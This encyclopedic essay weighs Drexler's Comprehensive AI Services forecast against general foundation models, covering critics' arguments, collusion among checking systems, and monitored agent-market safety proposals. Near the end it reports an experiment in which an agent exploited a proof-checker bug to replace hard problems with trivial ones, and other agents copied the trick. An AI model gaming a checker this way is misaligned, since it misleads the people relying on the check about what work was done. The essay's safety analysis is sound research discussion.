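# General-Purpose Foundation Models and the Comprehensive AI Services Forecast

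## The 2019 forecast of specialized AI services and the general models that followed

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which a large collection of AI systems, each with a limited job, has general ability together, so no single system needs to have it. Eric Drexler, until then best known for his work on nanotechnology, set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of about 200 pages from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The report presented CAIS partly as a description of where AI was already heading and partly as advice on how to keep it safe.

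Developers then did something Drexler had not foreseen. They built a few very large models, trained each one on broad data, and adapted it to thousands of different uses. These are called foundation models, or "general models" for short. People still disagree about whether this development proved the forecast wrong. The answer matters beyond Drexler's record as a forecaster, because much of his case that advanced AI could be safe rested on the systems being separate, limited and different from one another.

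### Services instead of a self-improving agent

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated, or it may be another program, as when the vision system in a self-driving car serves the planning system. In his words, services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and an AI service is an AI system that does this. The definition doesn't restrict how the system works inside or how much it knows, and it allows for agents. In his 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler counts a self-driving car, which plans and acts in the world, as both an agent and a service. The definition excludes systems that act on goals of their own, with no client.

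A fixed collection of translation, vision and planning systems, however large, would always lack something that somebody wants done. Drexler therefore made the collection "comprehensive" by including services that develop new services. When a client asks for something that no existing system can do, these development services clarify the request, propose a design, train a system, test it, release it, and revise it as feedback comes in. Humans do most of this work at first, and AI systems take over more of it with time. The ability to take on new tasks, which is roughly what people mean by general intelligence, then belongs to the collection as a whole. Drexler (2019) summarized this in a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, by saying that the "C" in CAIS plays the same role as the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

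Drexler was arguing against a particular picture of AGI, which in its usual version has one system become good enough at AI design to improve itself repeatedly, until it far exceeds human ability and pursues goals in the world that its makers may not share. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than humans at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", and Nick Bostrom examined the dangers at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

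Drexler accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but rejected the assumption that it required a single self-improving agent. He argued that advances in AI come from research and development, which consists of tasks such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. If AI can eventually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these, and each advance then speeds up the next. This process never requires a system to modify itself, and none of the tasks requires universal competence. In his view, combining them in one autonomous agent would make the engineering harder, hide the process from view, and offer nothing that separate systems could not.

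This claim is about whether the self-modifying agent is needed and when it would arrive. Drexler thought somebody would probably build it anyway "unless actively prevented", and that advanced services would make it easier to build. He expected very capable services, some of them useful for defence, to exist by then.

Drexler was arguing against the idea of an agent that rewrites itself. A general model whose weights stay fixed until its developer trains a new version doesn't fit that description, but it is also very different from the specialized components he had in mind. Much of the later argument comes from this mismatch. Drexler also mixed description with advice, which complicates the argument further because the advice could still be good even if the description turned out to be wrong.

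### The turn to general models

Drexler wrote the text as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018, and the institute published it in January 2019. A month later, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model trained to predict web text. In a review four years on, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler dates the change in direction to that paper and writes that the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

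The method that took over the field was in print before Drexler finished writing the report. The report's reference list includes the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, but not GPT-1 or BERT, two 2018 language models that had already shown how far one broad round of training could carry over to many tasks. These omissions may not mean much, since Drexler says in the preface that he made little effort at proper citation.

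Suppose a railway company wants software that sorts passengers' complaints into delays, refunds and staff. Traditionally, it would collect many thousands of complaints, have people label them, and train a network on them from scratch. The result is a specialist model that only sorts complaints.

The newer route starts with pretraining, which has nothing to do with railways. A developer runs an enormous body of text through a network and trains it to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Given "The 8:15 was forty minutes", the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower the average of

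$$-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

over the whole text. If the next word is "late" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it gave "late" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The only way to keep the penalty low across everything people write is to pick up grammar, a great many facts, the tone of an angry letter, some French, some programming, and so on.

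The company can now adapt the pretrained model by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset, such as two thousand labelled complaints, and adjusts the weights for the sorting task. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The company gives the model an instruction, perhaps with three sorted complaints as examples, followed by the new complaint, and the most likely continuation is the name of a pile. With a different instruction, the same weights will translate the complaint into French or draft an apology. When several services run on one foundation model in this way, it is their shared base model.

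Traditionally, a developer starts from a task and builds a system with roughly the abilities that the task requires. With a general-purpose model, the developer first trains a system with many abilities and then applies it to particular tasks.

### Five claims

The forecast is a bundle of claims, and they can fail separately. These five bear most directly on what happened after GPT-2.

1. Capability will come from many separately developed, task-focused systems. Drexler expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy to run on "substantially distinct computational systems", each drawing on narrower ones. (His full wording is that developers "will or readily could" build them so, which is a considerable hedge.) Part of the argument is the long success of modular software. Another part concerns learning. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely meet a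 child chasing a ball, which happens all the time on playgrounds, so the car does better with a separate model of human behaviour that has learned from many settings. The example cuts both ways, since it is also a reason to train one system on everything.

2. One system's generality meets diminishing returns. "Generality is a challenge, not a default", Drexler wrote, and even a system that generalizes well should gain less and less as developers stretch it over the whole range of human knowledge. He had two supporting arguments. One is about network design: it would be surprising if a single architecture were optimal for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English to French. That is a statement about the optimum, so a generalist that is merely good at all three does not refute it. The other is about training. Transfer between tasks was proving difficult even among similar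 video games, and Drexler asked in his talk what reward could possibly cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would think of that as one task. Next-token prediction turned out to be a fairly good answer for the chemistry and the Greek.

3. Broad knowledge is compatible with a bounded task. The leading example in the report is machine translation, where text goes in and text comes out however much history or chemistry the system has absorbed. In Drexler's words, "Bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge." Of the five claims this is the friendliest to general models, and he made it before they existed in their present form.

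4. Developers can bound what a system is able to do. This goes further than the translation point. A system may be bounded in output (it returns only task results), in competence (it is unable to do other tasks) or in motive (it pursues nothing beyond the task), and here Drexler was claiming competence. Spare abilities cost computation, so a developer who optimizes hard for one task and counts the cost will squeeze them out. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path". Information sets limits too: nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Drexler allowed that the edges of a system's competence may be fuzzy, but expected abilities far from its task to be "reliably absent", and he listed several further ways to constrain a system from outside. The squeezing argument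 depends on the developer paying for off-task abilities. In a pretrained model somebody has already paid for them, and it is taking them out that costs extra.

5. Diverse, independent systems can check one another. Drexler imagined several systems proposing answers to a question while others look for flaws, so that a deception succeeds only if every critic goes along with it. He set out the conditions that make such collusion easier: few participants, schemes that survive a defector or two, similar histories and objectives, repeated dealings in which everyone can see everyone's moves, and common knowledge of all this. His remedy was to reverse them, with many different systems that keep no memory between problems and receive only the information their task requires. The claim leans heavily on difference. "Diversity among AI systems is essential to providing independent checks", he wrote,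 and two services on one base model have most of their history in common.

The claims also depend on one another less than their appearance in the same forecast suggests. General models could dominate the market, which would count against separate development, while translation services built on them still returned only translations. Or developers could fine-tune many specialists from one base model, which would provide variety in tasks but not the independence that the checking argument requires.

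### Room for generality, and three readings

Drexler wrote of "differentiated (but not necessarily narrow)" systems, and expected the architecture of complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic". He explained breadth most fully with a picture he called task space.

In this picture, every possible task is a point in a many-dimensional space, with similar tasks close together. A service is a tile covering the tasks it can handle, so broader services are larger tiles. A gap between tiles marks a service that nobody has built yet. A second layer of systems lies behind the gaps and can learn new tasks on demand. These systems are also broad tiles, but they are slow on first use because they need data and computation for training. A third layer consists of systems that carry out AI research, which are broader still and need even more resources. Together, the layers leave no task permanently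 uncovered, which is what "comprehensive" means in this picture.

Drexler thought that engineers might build something like this quite literally. Deep-learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, or vectors. If a system did the same for tasks and services, it could route a task with vector $q$ to the service whose vector $k$ gives the highest cosine similarity,

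$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert}.$$

In a high-dimensional space, two random vectors almost always have a similarity score close to zero, so a clearly positive score is good evidence of a real match. Alibaba was already using this kind of nearest-neighbour search to recommend products across billions of items and customers. Drexler held that the picture would remain useful for thinking even if another mechanism did the routing.

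A foundation model can be represented in task space as a single service covering a very large region. Drexler noted that when a task lands near an existing service, the network behind that service is a candidate for fine-tuning. This is close to current practice, but he pictured developers starting from whichever service was nearest, while they now start nearly every time from the same few models. He thought that fluid matching of tasks to services would make it less urgent to broaden any one system.

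The Comprehensive AI Services model sets no limit on how broad a service can be, so on its own it is compatible with almost any future, including one in which a single service covers every task. The forecast is testable because it also expects separate development and diminishing returns, which together imply many services of moderate breadth.

There are three readings of the shift to general models. The first is that it refuted the forecast, because capability came from a few broad systems trained as wholes, an approach Drexler had thought unpromising. The second, which is close to Drexler's view in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, is that general models deliver the forecast's services in a different way, since a broadly capable system is easy to adapt to a focused role ("Generality facilitates specialization"). The third is that the shift moved the generality that matters for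 safety into the shared base model, where it remains even when every service built on that model looks properly bounded.

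## The case that general models refuted the forecast

Critics made the main argument against Drexler's forecast before general models existed. In early 2019, they objected that developers would get better results from one large system trained as a whole than from an assembly of separate ones. If so, the separation between systems that Drexler relied on for safety would be the first thing developers abandoned.

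### Integrated systems against assembled ones

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had discussed the model with Drexler over several months. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he objected that it is hard to make sure each service is safe if they are powerful, and hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent if they are weak.

The second half of the dilemma depends on how hard it is to divide up work, and Ngo's example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept shifting as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how a single service that did all the understanding would work with another that did the writing. Ngo objected only to modules whose roles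 people have to specify, or at least be able to follow. He expected whatever structure training finds by itself to outperform these, because "we aren't smart enough" to know what the best structure is. He pointed out that without the requirement that each service perform a known task, every lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

Ngo also noted that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, putting them in one system is more efficient, especially if that system can pick up a new task without retraining. He called this ability meta-learning and thought it fit poorly into CAIS. This part of his essay has held up best, since a general model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

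Other parts now look less accurate. Ngo thought the most likely route to a strongly superhuman system was an agent with open-ended goals, and he noted that many researchers expected to get there by training agents in simulated worlds. But today's models got their breadth mostly from predicting text. He also sympathized with one of Drexler's main claims, that services would replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He wrote that this could happen, for example, if deep learning kept succeeding wherever data was plentiful but never produced general reasoning.

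Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had published a summary of Drexler's report, made a sharper claim after exchanging emails with Drexler. He held that, with enough computation, data and model size, an opaque and well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services on any particular task. He was thinking of end-to-end training. An older translation program might parse a sentence into a grammatical tree and then translate the tree. With end-to-end training, the developer trains one network to turn the original sentence into the finished translation, using errors in the translation to adjust every part of the network at once.

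Shah's best evidence was that switching to end-to-end training had brought large gains in computer vision, language processing and robotics. He said the rest of his case was intuition. He thought our unspoken sense of other people was still far better than psychologists' theories, despite the huge amount of work put into them. He suspected that people break large jobs into parts to cope with having small brains. He expected modular services to come first and integrated systems to replace them gradually.

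Shah's claim concerned only performance, and he granted that a structured system would cope better with situations unlike its training. He also thought it reasonable to expect that the integrated systems would still be specialized for bounded tasks. A thousand opaque networks, each trained end to end on its own job, would have proved Shah right and still been consistent with much of Drexler's forecast. General models went further than Shah had predicted, because one round of training covered all those jobs together.

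### Drexler's reply on end-to-end training

Drexler had already answered this argument in section 17.4 of his report, to which he referred Shah. A translation system has one input and one output to train between, whereas a system that does everything has many. Drexler asked what inputs, internal design, outputs and objectives could efficiently and effectively train one undifferentiated system to converse, drive and do AI research. He called it "implausible" that applying reinforcement learning to a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. In the emails, he added that end-to-end training looked like a route to broad ability because existing systems were narrow and their parts therefore formed chains, whereas a broad system would be a network, more wide than deep. He also expected few direct links between distant fields such as organic synthesis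 and ancient Greek, and thought this was due to the tasks themselves, regardless of the limits of human minds.

The reply has held up poorly for text, since next-token prediction gives every task the same kind of input, output and objective. This works because people had already recorded an enormous amount of their work as text, so thousands of different tasks could be trained as one. Driving fits this approach less easily because no body of text records the steering movements.

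His point about sparse links is harder to judge. One network that knows both chemistry and Greek may keep them in largely separate parts, so the success of general models doesn't show that either subject helps with the other. A reader of the emails proposed a direct test: train two networks on unrelated tasks, connect their internal layers, and see how strong the connections become. (The example was a network that plays Mario and one that translates Greek.)

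Another reader asked why anyone had to choose. Suppose a language-modelling service feeds several others, including text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator. Each could send its errors back to the language service, which would use them to improve the representation they all share. This is very close to a shared base model, and the reader thought Drexler's definition allowed it. Shah broadly agreed but thought the shared representation would become harder for people to interpret as it grew more integrated.

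Drexler had foreseen that drawback too. Just before section 17.4, he considered what would follow if end-to-end training did scale to extremely broad abilities, at reasonable cost and with good results. Advanced systems might then lack the "engineering affordances" of differentiated ones, and developers might be unable to identify what each component does, isolate it, and train and test it intensively. He argued that this wouldn't happen, and concluded that powerful reinforcement learning methods were not "harbingers of omnicompetent black-box AI". For anyone who thinks the forecast failed, this is the most useful passage in the report, because Drexler described what would be lost if end-to-end training scaled this way, and it largely has, although through text prediction.

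### What readers in 2019 took the forecast to predict

In 2019, some readers tried to work out in an online discussion what CAIS predicted. They looked for its boldest predictions for the next ten years, meaning those that were fairly likely under CAIS but unlikely under the view associated with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a single dominant AI. Their interpretations are better evidence of what CAIS predicted than later ones, because it is easy to read a prediction into a long report after the event.

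One participant guessed that Drexler would put the chance of research shifting away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade at 15%, and that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, would say 25%. Deep learning is still here, but by those guesses both sides would have thought this likely, so neither gets much credit.

Another participant proposed a test based on a list of difficult jobs, such as lawyer, doctor, engineer and chief executive. A job would count as automatable once a publicly available AI service let a skilled person do it equally well in under a quarter of the usual time, or let someone with little training do it about as fast as a specialist. The participant predicted that over 75% of the listed jobs would meet this standard within 75% of the time remaining before a single superhuman AGI. The prediction is concrete, but nobody can score it until the AGI arrives, because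 the deadline depends on that date.

The discussion came closest to the later dispute when one reader took CAIS to imply "poor returns to building general services compared to specialised ones", while allowing that this might be a claim about economics more than about intelligence. On that reading, the forecast was wrong. Another participant replied that it depended on what "general" meant. It would be wasteful to build a system with a broad understanding of the world and use it only for surgery, but a general method could still be worthwhile, as it was when Google Translate moved from parse trees to neural networks. On this second reading, CAIS predicted poor returns to "task-general AI systems" but not to "general AI building blocks".

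This distinction made sense in 2019, when a building block usually meant a network design or a training method, which does nothing useful until somebody trains it for a task. A foundation model is a building block that can already do the tasks. A hospital software company may buy one to summarize operation notes, and the same component can draft a contract or explain a poem. The distinction protects the forecast only if one counts the model as a part and overlooks everything it can do on its own.

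### The 2023 reassessment

In 2023, with GPT-4 available for comparison, AI forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett wrote that Drexler's report had neglected foundation models and that the omission mattered. His impression from the report was that developers would train a model from scratch for each task, using as little computation as the task allowed, and that automation would spread slowly from the tasks that were cheapest to automate to the most expensive. He said Drexler may not have meant this. Training a separate model for each task made sense on 2018 budgets, but it is extremely wasteful when good performance takes 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, because one broad training run can serve almost every task. One of the economic conclusions Barnett drew was that progress could come in a large lump, contrary to what the economist Robin Hanson had expected.

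For Drexler, "general intelligence" described the whole collection of services. Barnett also thought the term now described one large model's ability to transfer its knowledge to almost any task, which he compared to the way people take on new jobs.

Several readers doubted that this counted against Drexler. One pointed to the passages on broad knowledge and suspected that people were confusing narrow goals with narrow knowledge. Barnett answered that his point was about the cost of automation, which developers could now share across tasks, not about how much the systems knew. Another remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building, so a concentrated industry was no surprise to him. Barnett accepted this too. He still agreed with much of the model, perhaps even its core, but thought it needed an update.

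Barnett had written that Drexler's picture missed some crucial details, and one commenter thought this was a slight understatement. As the commenter understood it, CAIS depended on two conditions. First, people would supervise most sectors of the economy and relax their supervision only as they came to trust subsystems they understood well enough. Second, the existing economy would stay slightly more sophisticated than the best general AI, leaving little for a rogue system to exploit and little reason to invest in general systems. The commenter wrote that a world of foundation models "probably wrecks both", though they might be recoverable. The commenter was right about investment, since general systems have attracted a great deal of money. This criticism is also broader than Barnett's because it applies to Drexler's safety plan as well as his forecasting record.

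### Many AIs or one

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Another commenter called that claim false, and the argument that followed contains the strongest case that general models refuted the forecast.

The critic argued that there were millions of AIs only in the trivial sense that GPT-4 ran in many copies, and that Yudkowsky had always assumed an AGI would copy itself. The important question was how much the copies differed. They had the same memories and, apart from the effects of the prompt, the same values. When OpenAI upgraded the model, every copy received the upgrade. The system wasn't modular and had no internal factions. Drexler had described services that people would combine like products and businesses. The critic said the field could have developed that way, but "instead we have three big labs with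 three big foundation models."

Barnett conceded that identical copies were a significant point against Drexler, but denied that they made a unified entity. He argued that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals, and was "just a bounded service", which was what Drexler had been talking about. He also thought it speculative to say that the copies had no factions, since as far as he knew nobody had yet observed groups of them coordinating. On modularity, he argued that human assistants are also highly general, yet human labour is still divided into separate jobs.

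The critic replied that OpenAI sold GPT-4 as a service for business reasons, which revealed little about its underlying nature, and accused Barnett of retreating to an easier claim. But they were mostly looking for different evidence. The critic counted similarity among the copies as evidence, while Barnett wanted to see them act together. Copies can be similar without acting together. If two copies of a chess program play each other, they have the same code and knowledge, but each tries to beat the other because they play opposite sides of the board. The critic would answer that the side of the board is like a prompt, and that the goals of future systems will increasingly be "in the weights", where every copy has them. Part of the critic's reasoning was that companies were deliberately training values into their models.

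The critic suggested making forecasts or bets and checking again in two years. More than three years have now passed, long enough to judge some of these expectations.

The critic expected general models to become agents, and they have. The critic had in mind something like Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to work through a goal step by step. Companies now sell agents that can finish software jobs of a day or more. The critic also said that millions of different fine-tuned versions of the biggest models, owned by different companies, would count in Drexler's favour. This was already happening with smaller models such as Llama, but the critic didn't expect it for the biggest ones. That seems mostly right so far, since customers usually adapt the largest models with instructions and tools instead of fine-tuning them. The claim about shared memories has weakened, because many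 assistants now keep notes on their own users outside the weights.

Barnett's main point has held up better than one might expect now that models act as agents. Copies of a model routinely work together in teams, but typically on a job a person has given them, and a team of agents with a client still fits Drexler's definition of a service. Whether copies would also cooperate towards a long-term goal that nobody gave them depends on whether training has put such a goal in their shared weights, which cannot be inferred from the number of copies or their skill at teamwork.

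## The case that general models now deliver the forecast's services

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Barnett thought Drexler could be forgiven for leaving out foundation models, because the report appeared only months after fine-tuning caught on for language models. Drexler went further in defending the report in his own 2023 review, writing that its abstract model fits today's reality "quite well", even though the technology had taken him by surprise.

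### One technology in many roles

Drexler admitted that he had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services. In 2023 he instead saw one kind of model translating, summarizing, holding conversations, answering medical questions, writing code and searching the internet. But the 2019 report had told readers to look at services and ignore how developers implement them, and by that standard one model in six roles provides six services. GPT-4 provided one such service for the review itself by writing the first drafts of its section summaries. Drexler was the client, the task was bounded, and GPT-4's other abilities were irrelevant to it.

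Developers still have to adapt the model to each role, and Drexler held that this adaptation improves performance, cuts costs and makes behaviour more reliable. He also wrote that "Generality facilitates specialization", meaning that a general model is easier to adapt because it already has many of the basic skills a role requires.

The 2019 report also anticipated the economics of general models more closely than its critics acknowledged. It used self-driving cars to show why AI systems need not learn individually. A developer can pool the experience of a whole fleet, train centrally, and spread the cost over every car that downloads the result. In 2023 Drexler described fine-tuned foundation models as an even broader form of this pooling. That seems fair, although the fleet's pooled experience was limited to driving.

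Drexler found some reassurance in how language models learn. A model can learn a great deal about the world by predicting text, without acting in the world or pursuing goals there, and he thought this reduced the need to train agents by trial and error in open-ended, human-like environments. That reassurance has since weakened. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, that the later stages of training, often built on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to match or exceed pretraining in computation.

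### What Drexler conceded

Drexler argued in 2019 that packing every ability, including AI research, into a single agent would make the engineering harder. In 2023 he conceded that language models show how broad abilities can fit in a single system, which undercuts the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". Presumably only the part about self-improvement survives. A language model holds many skills in one network, but a laboratory still develops its successor, using separate data, experiments and tests.

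He also wrote that general agents may be "more directly accessible than previously thought", and that people will probably build them even though services have made them less valuable. One reader of the review disputed that services have made agents less valuable, arguing that an agent that could earn money on request, with little or no supervision, would be worth a lot to its owner even if services could already do everything the productive economy needs.

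In 2019 Drexler argued that services had the advantage of being more accessible than AGI, because they grow out of ordinary research and development while AGI would need conceptual breakthroughs. Services lose most of that advantage if the same general model can become either a translation service or an open-ended agent. Drexler also found the new technology "far from reassuring" because a model that can imitate all kinds of people can imitate a dangerous one, regardless of what a rational agent would have reason to do.

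### AI as a resource

Drexler took the argument further in a series of online articles, which he drew together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. It starts from the claim that AI is "a resource, not a thing". People ask what "the AI" will want, he argues, because every intelligence they have met evolved in an animal that had to survive. Today's AI is a supply of models that developers copy, combine and put into thousands of roles.

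Drexler's plan for using very powerful AI safely copies the way people run large projects. A space programme, for example, can reach the Moon even though no one in it understands the whole spacecraft. In his plan, several models compete to propose plans, others criticize them, and people choose among them with AI advice. Specialized systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan, each with a set budget and limited authority, while others monitor the results. Most of the safety comes from this organization, so the models inside it could be very broad. This is a significant change from 2019, when Drexler also relied on each system being unable to do the others' jobs.

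As support, he points to the spread of compound systems, in which developers connect several models and tools, and cites a 2024 article from Berkeley AI Research reporting that the best results increasingly come from such systems. This is decent evidence that people use AI as a component, but weaker evidence about how many different models there are, because a widely used resource can still come from a single source, as when a city gets its electricity from one power station.

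### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a similar picture in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They cite Drexler's model as a precedent and argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills and tools. No single agent would have general ability, but by passing tasks to one another, the agents could together do what none of them could do alone.

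Their hypothetical example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to pull the revenue and income figures out of the filings, and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then writes up the results. The agents differ mainly in their tools, so one general model with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could do all four jobs.

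Tomašev and colleagues base their case for specialists mostly on cost. They argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often settle for something cheaper that is good enough, and demand will support a large population of specialized agents. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, they add, custom models may still cost slightly less. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes a related incentive: a company that builds an application on a large model takes on burdens such as running costs, and so has a reason to depend on the model less. Both arguments are about incentives, and Tomašev and colleagues offer no price comparison. A business that picks a cheaper model may also be picking a smaller general model rather than a specialized one.

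Tomašev and colleagues give two further reasons. Current models have patchy skills, solving doctoral-level problems but failing at some easy ones, which leaves gaps for other agents to fill. And the software that developers build around a model to improve it at one kind of work can make it worse at others, which produces specialists by accident. The first reason has weakened. They cite a limit of under three hours for the software tasks that most models could complete, and agents now often exceed it.

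The patchwork's safety advantage is that people can see the transactions between agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets in which each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, logs record what it does, and automatic brakes slow trading when something looks wrong. They think this could be easier to govern than the hidden reasoning of a single AGI. The advantage shrinks if one general model does the whole financial report, because no agents trade and a market regulator has much less to inspect.

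*From AGI to ASI* is less sure about specialists. Matija Franklin worked on both papers, so their views are not fully independent. Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new methods and AI that speeds up AI research. They say specialization may make AI more efficient, but call it "often superficial" in today's groups. Usually a developer has given copies of a general model different prompts, or the copies have divided up the work among themselves. The gains often come from many agents working at once.

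Human organizations benefit from parallel work too, but also from people knowing different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical language models can gain in the second way. They remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm and hunt. People specialize partly because their lives are short. A copy of a model is no worse at physics after a morning of preparing tax returns, so one of the strongest reasons for human specialization doesn't apply to models.

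### Could anything count against the model?

Because a service can have any breadth, Drexler's forecast would fit even a future in which a single general model did all the world's paid intellectual work. The main objection to the second reading is therefore that nothing general models do could refute the forecast.

Parts of the 2019 report support the objection. Drexler wrote of new services "both narrow and broad" and called his model "extraordinarily flexible". He argued that any technology able to produce an AGI agent could be used for services instead, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. His workshop slides offer more direct support, since he answered the question of what AI systems do today with "Perform tasks (i.e., provide services)".

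Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be open to refutation by some possible observation. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) uses this test against claims that language models have reached human-level intelligence. The statement that AI will consist of services also does badly on it. Drexler's definition of a service requires a client, so the statement would be refuted if most AI systems worked for nobody. But a fair number of self-directed agents wouldn't refute it, because Drexler also expected somebody to build them eventually.

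Drexler can reasonably reply that much of this was never meant as a forecast. In the slides he calls the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and he says the later essay is "not an exercise in prediction". "Division of labour" is a useful idea that no observation could refute, and "AI services" may be another. But in the same essay he says the framework "anticipated" the rise of compound systems and orchestration. Compound systems can't be evidence for the framework if a single giant model would not have been evidence against it.

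The five more specific claims are in better shape, though accepting the second reading costs Drexler some of them.

The claim that developers "readily could" build separate systems would be true even in a world with a single giant model, so only the stronger claim that they "will" can be tested. That claim did badly for text. In his 2023 review, Drexler made a new forecast of the same kind, that the leading general-purpose language systems would very likely use several models even for language tasks. This forecast means little if the models differ only in their prompts and not in their weights.

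To test the patchwork hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields. Ten copies of a model will often beat one copy just by doing ten times as much work, so a fair test of specialization would give one general model, or a team of its copies, the same tools and total computation as the specialists.

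Drexler's claim that generality has diminishing returns is the one the second reading weakens most, because on that reading breadth is a cheap starting point for building specialists rather than a difficulty. One can still argue that a specialist outperforms a general model on the specialist's own task at equal cost, and comparing the two on the same work can settle that.

The claim that broad knowledge is compatible with a bounded task is nearly impossible to refute, because it is only a claim about what is possible. One well-behaved translation system is enough to prove it, however many others misbehave. Drexler's 2023 judgement that prompting and fine-tuning leave task focus "flawed, but bounded" is easier to refute, since people can count the flaws.

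His claim about competence is the most open to challenge of the five. When a translation service runs on a general model, that model can usually also plan a vehicle path, which he had ruled out. A small model distilled for translation alone might still fit his claim. But anyone who says that general models now deliver the forecast's services has to give up limited competence as a bound on the services that run directly on them, and rely on limits to output or motive instead.

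The remaining claim is that diverse systems can check one another. In 2023 Drexler thought developers could make models diverse enough through training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting. In his later essay, he adds opposed roles and limited communication. Tomašev and colleagues mention that the agents in a patchwork may be copies of one base model, and consider this an advantage because it reduces conflict among them. In Drexler's account, however, agents with similar histories are more likely to collude.

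Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents then objected to the cheating, tried to warn the conference organizers, and finally staged a boycott, though no one had instructed them to act as critics. They had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters. The experimenters concluded that the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to do both.

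## The case that the risk moved to the shared base model

On the third reading, many AI products do now look like Drexler's services, since they perform specific tasks such as translating text or sorting complaints. But the general model inside such a product keeps its other abilities and any flaws left by training, and thousands of other products may run on the same weights.

### Four layers

People use "the AI" to mean several different things, which makes this argument hard to follow. The railway company's complaint sorter has four layers, and "general" means something different at each.

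The lowest layer is the base weights, which a developer pretrained without any help from the railway company. Here "general" refers to everything the weights could do with prompting or fine-tuning, and nobody has a complete list of those capabilities.

The adapted model is the next layer above the base weights. The developer has usually fine-tuned the weights to follow instructions, and the railway company may have fine-tuned them again on its labelled complaints. At this layer, "general" refers to what the model does when someone asks. If the company's version answers every message, even a request for a poem, with "delays", "refunds" or "staff", its behaviour has become narrow, though its abilities may still be broad.

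The deployed product adds the company's instructions, filters, tools and permissions to the model. At this layer, "general" refers to what a user can do with the product. A sorter whose software rejects everything except the three labels is narrow, whatever model it uses.

The top layer is the whole set of products on the market, which is general if there is a product for nearly every task. Drexler located general intelligence in this layer. On the third reading, the bottom layer now has a second kind of generality, which is easy to overlook because most people see only the products.

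### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) make the best-known version of the argument in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the Stanford report that named foundation models. They describe these models as distinctive for their emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. Homogenization means that more and more applications rely on the same methods, and eventually on the same model.

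In their account, both have grown in three steps. With machine learning, programmers stopped specifying how to do a task and let a program work it out from examples, so one learning algorithm could serve many applications. Deep learning then let networks learn the features that experts used to design by hand, and one network design could serve many applications. With foundation models, abilities emerge, such as picking up a task from a prompt, and the applications share the trained model itself.

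Either trend would be easier to manage alone. A shared base model that engineers understood thoroughly would be like a well-tested grade of steel, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest documenting base models the way manufacturers document metals and plastics. If every company had its own poorly understood model, an unexpected problem would mostly stay in one product. When every product is built on the same poorly understood model, that problem can appear in any of them.

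*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* claims that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaws in the base model. This claim is the weak point in the argument. The same report says that a model that can produce toxic text might be tolerable if the product around it takes suitable precautions, which is a reason to doubt that every flaw reaches the user. Researchers can measure how much the base model's flaws persist in an adapted model.

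### Descent from a few ancestors

Barnett made a similar point in his 2023 reassessment of Drexler. He expected most important AI systems to be modified versions of a few base models, so a problem in one base model might carry over to systems throughout the economy. But only a few companies would develop the base models, which should make their development easier to control, and he thought the two effects roughly cancelled out.

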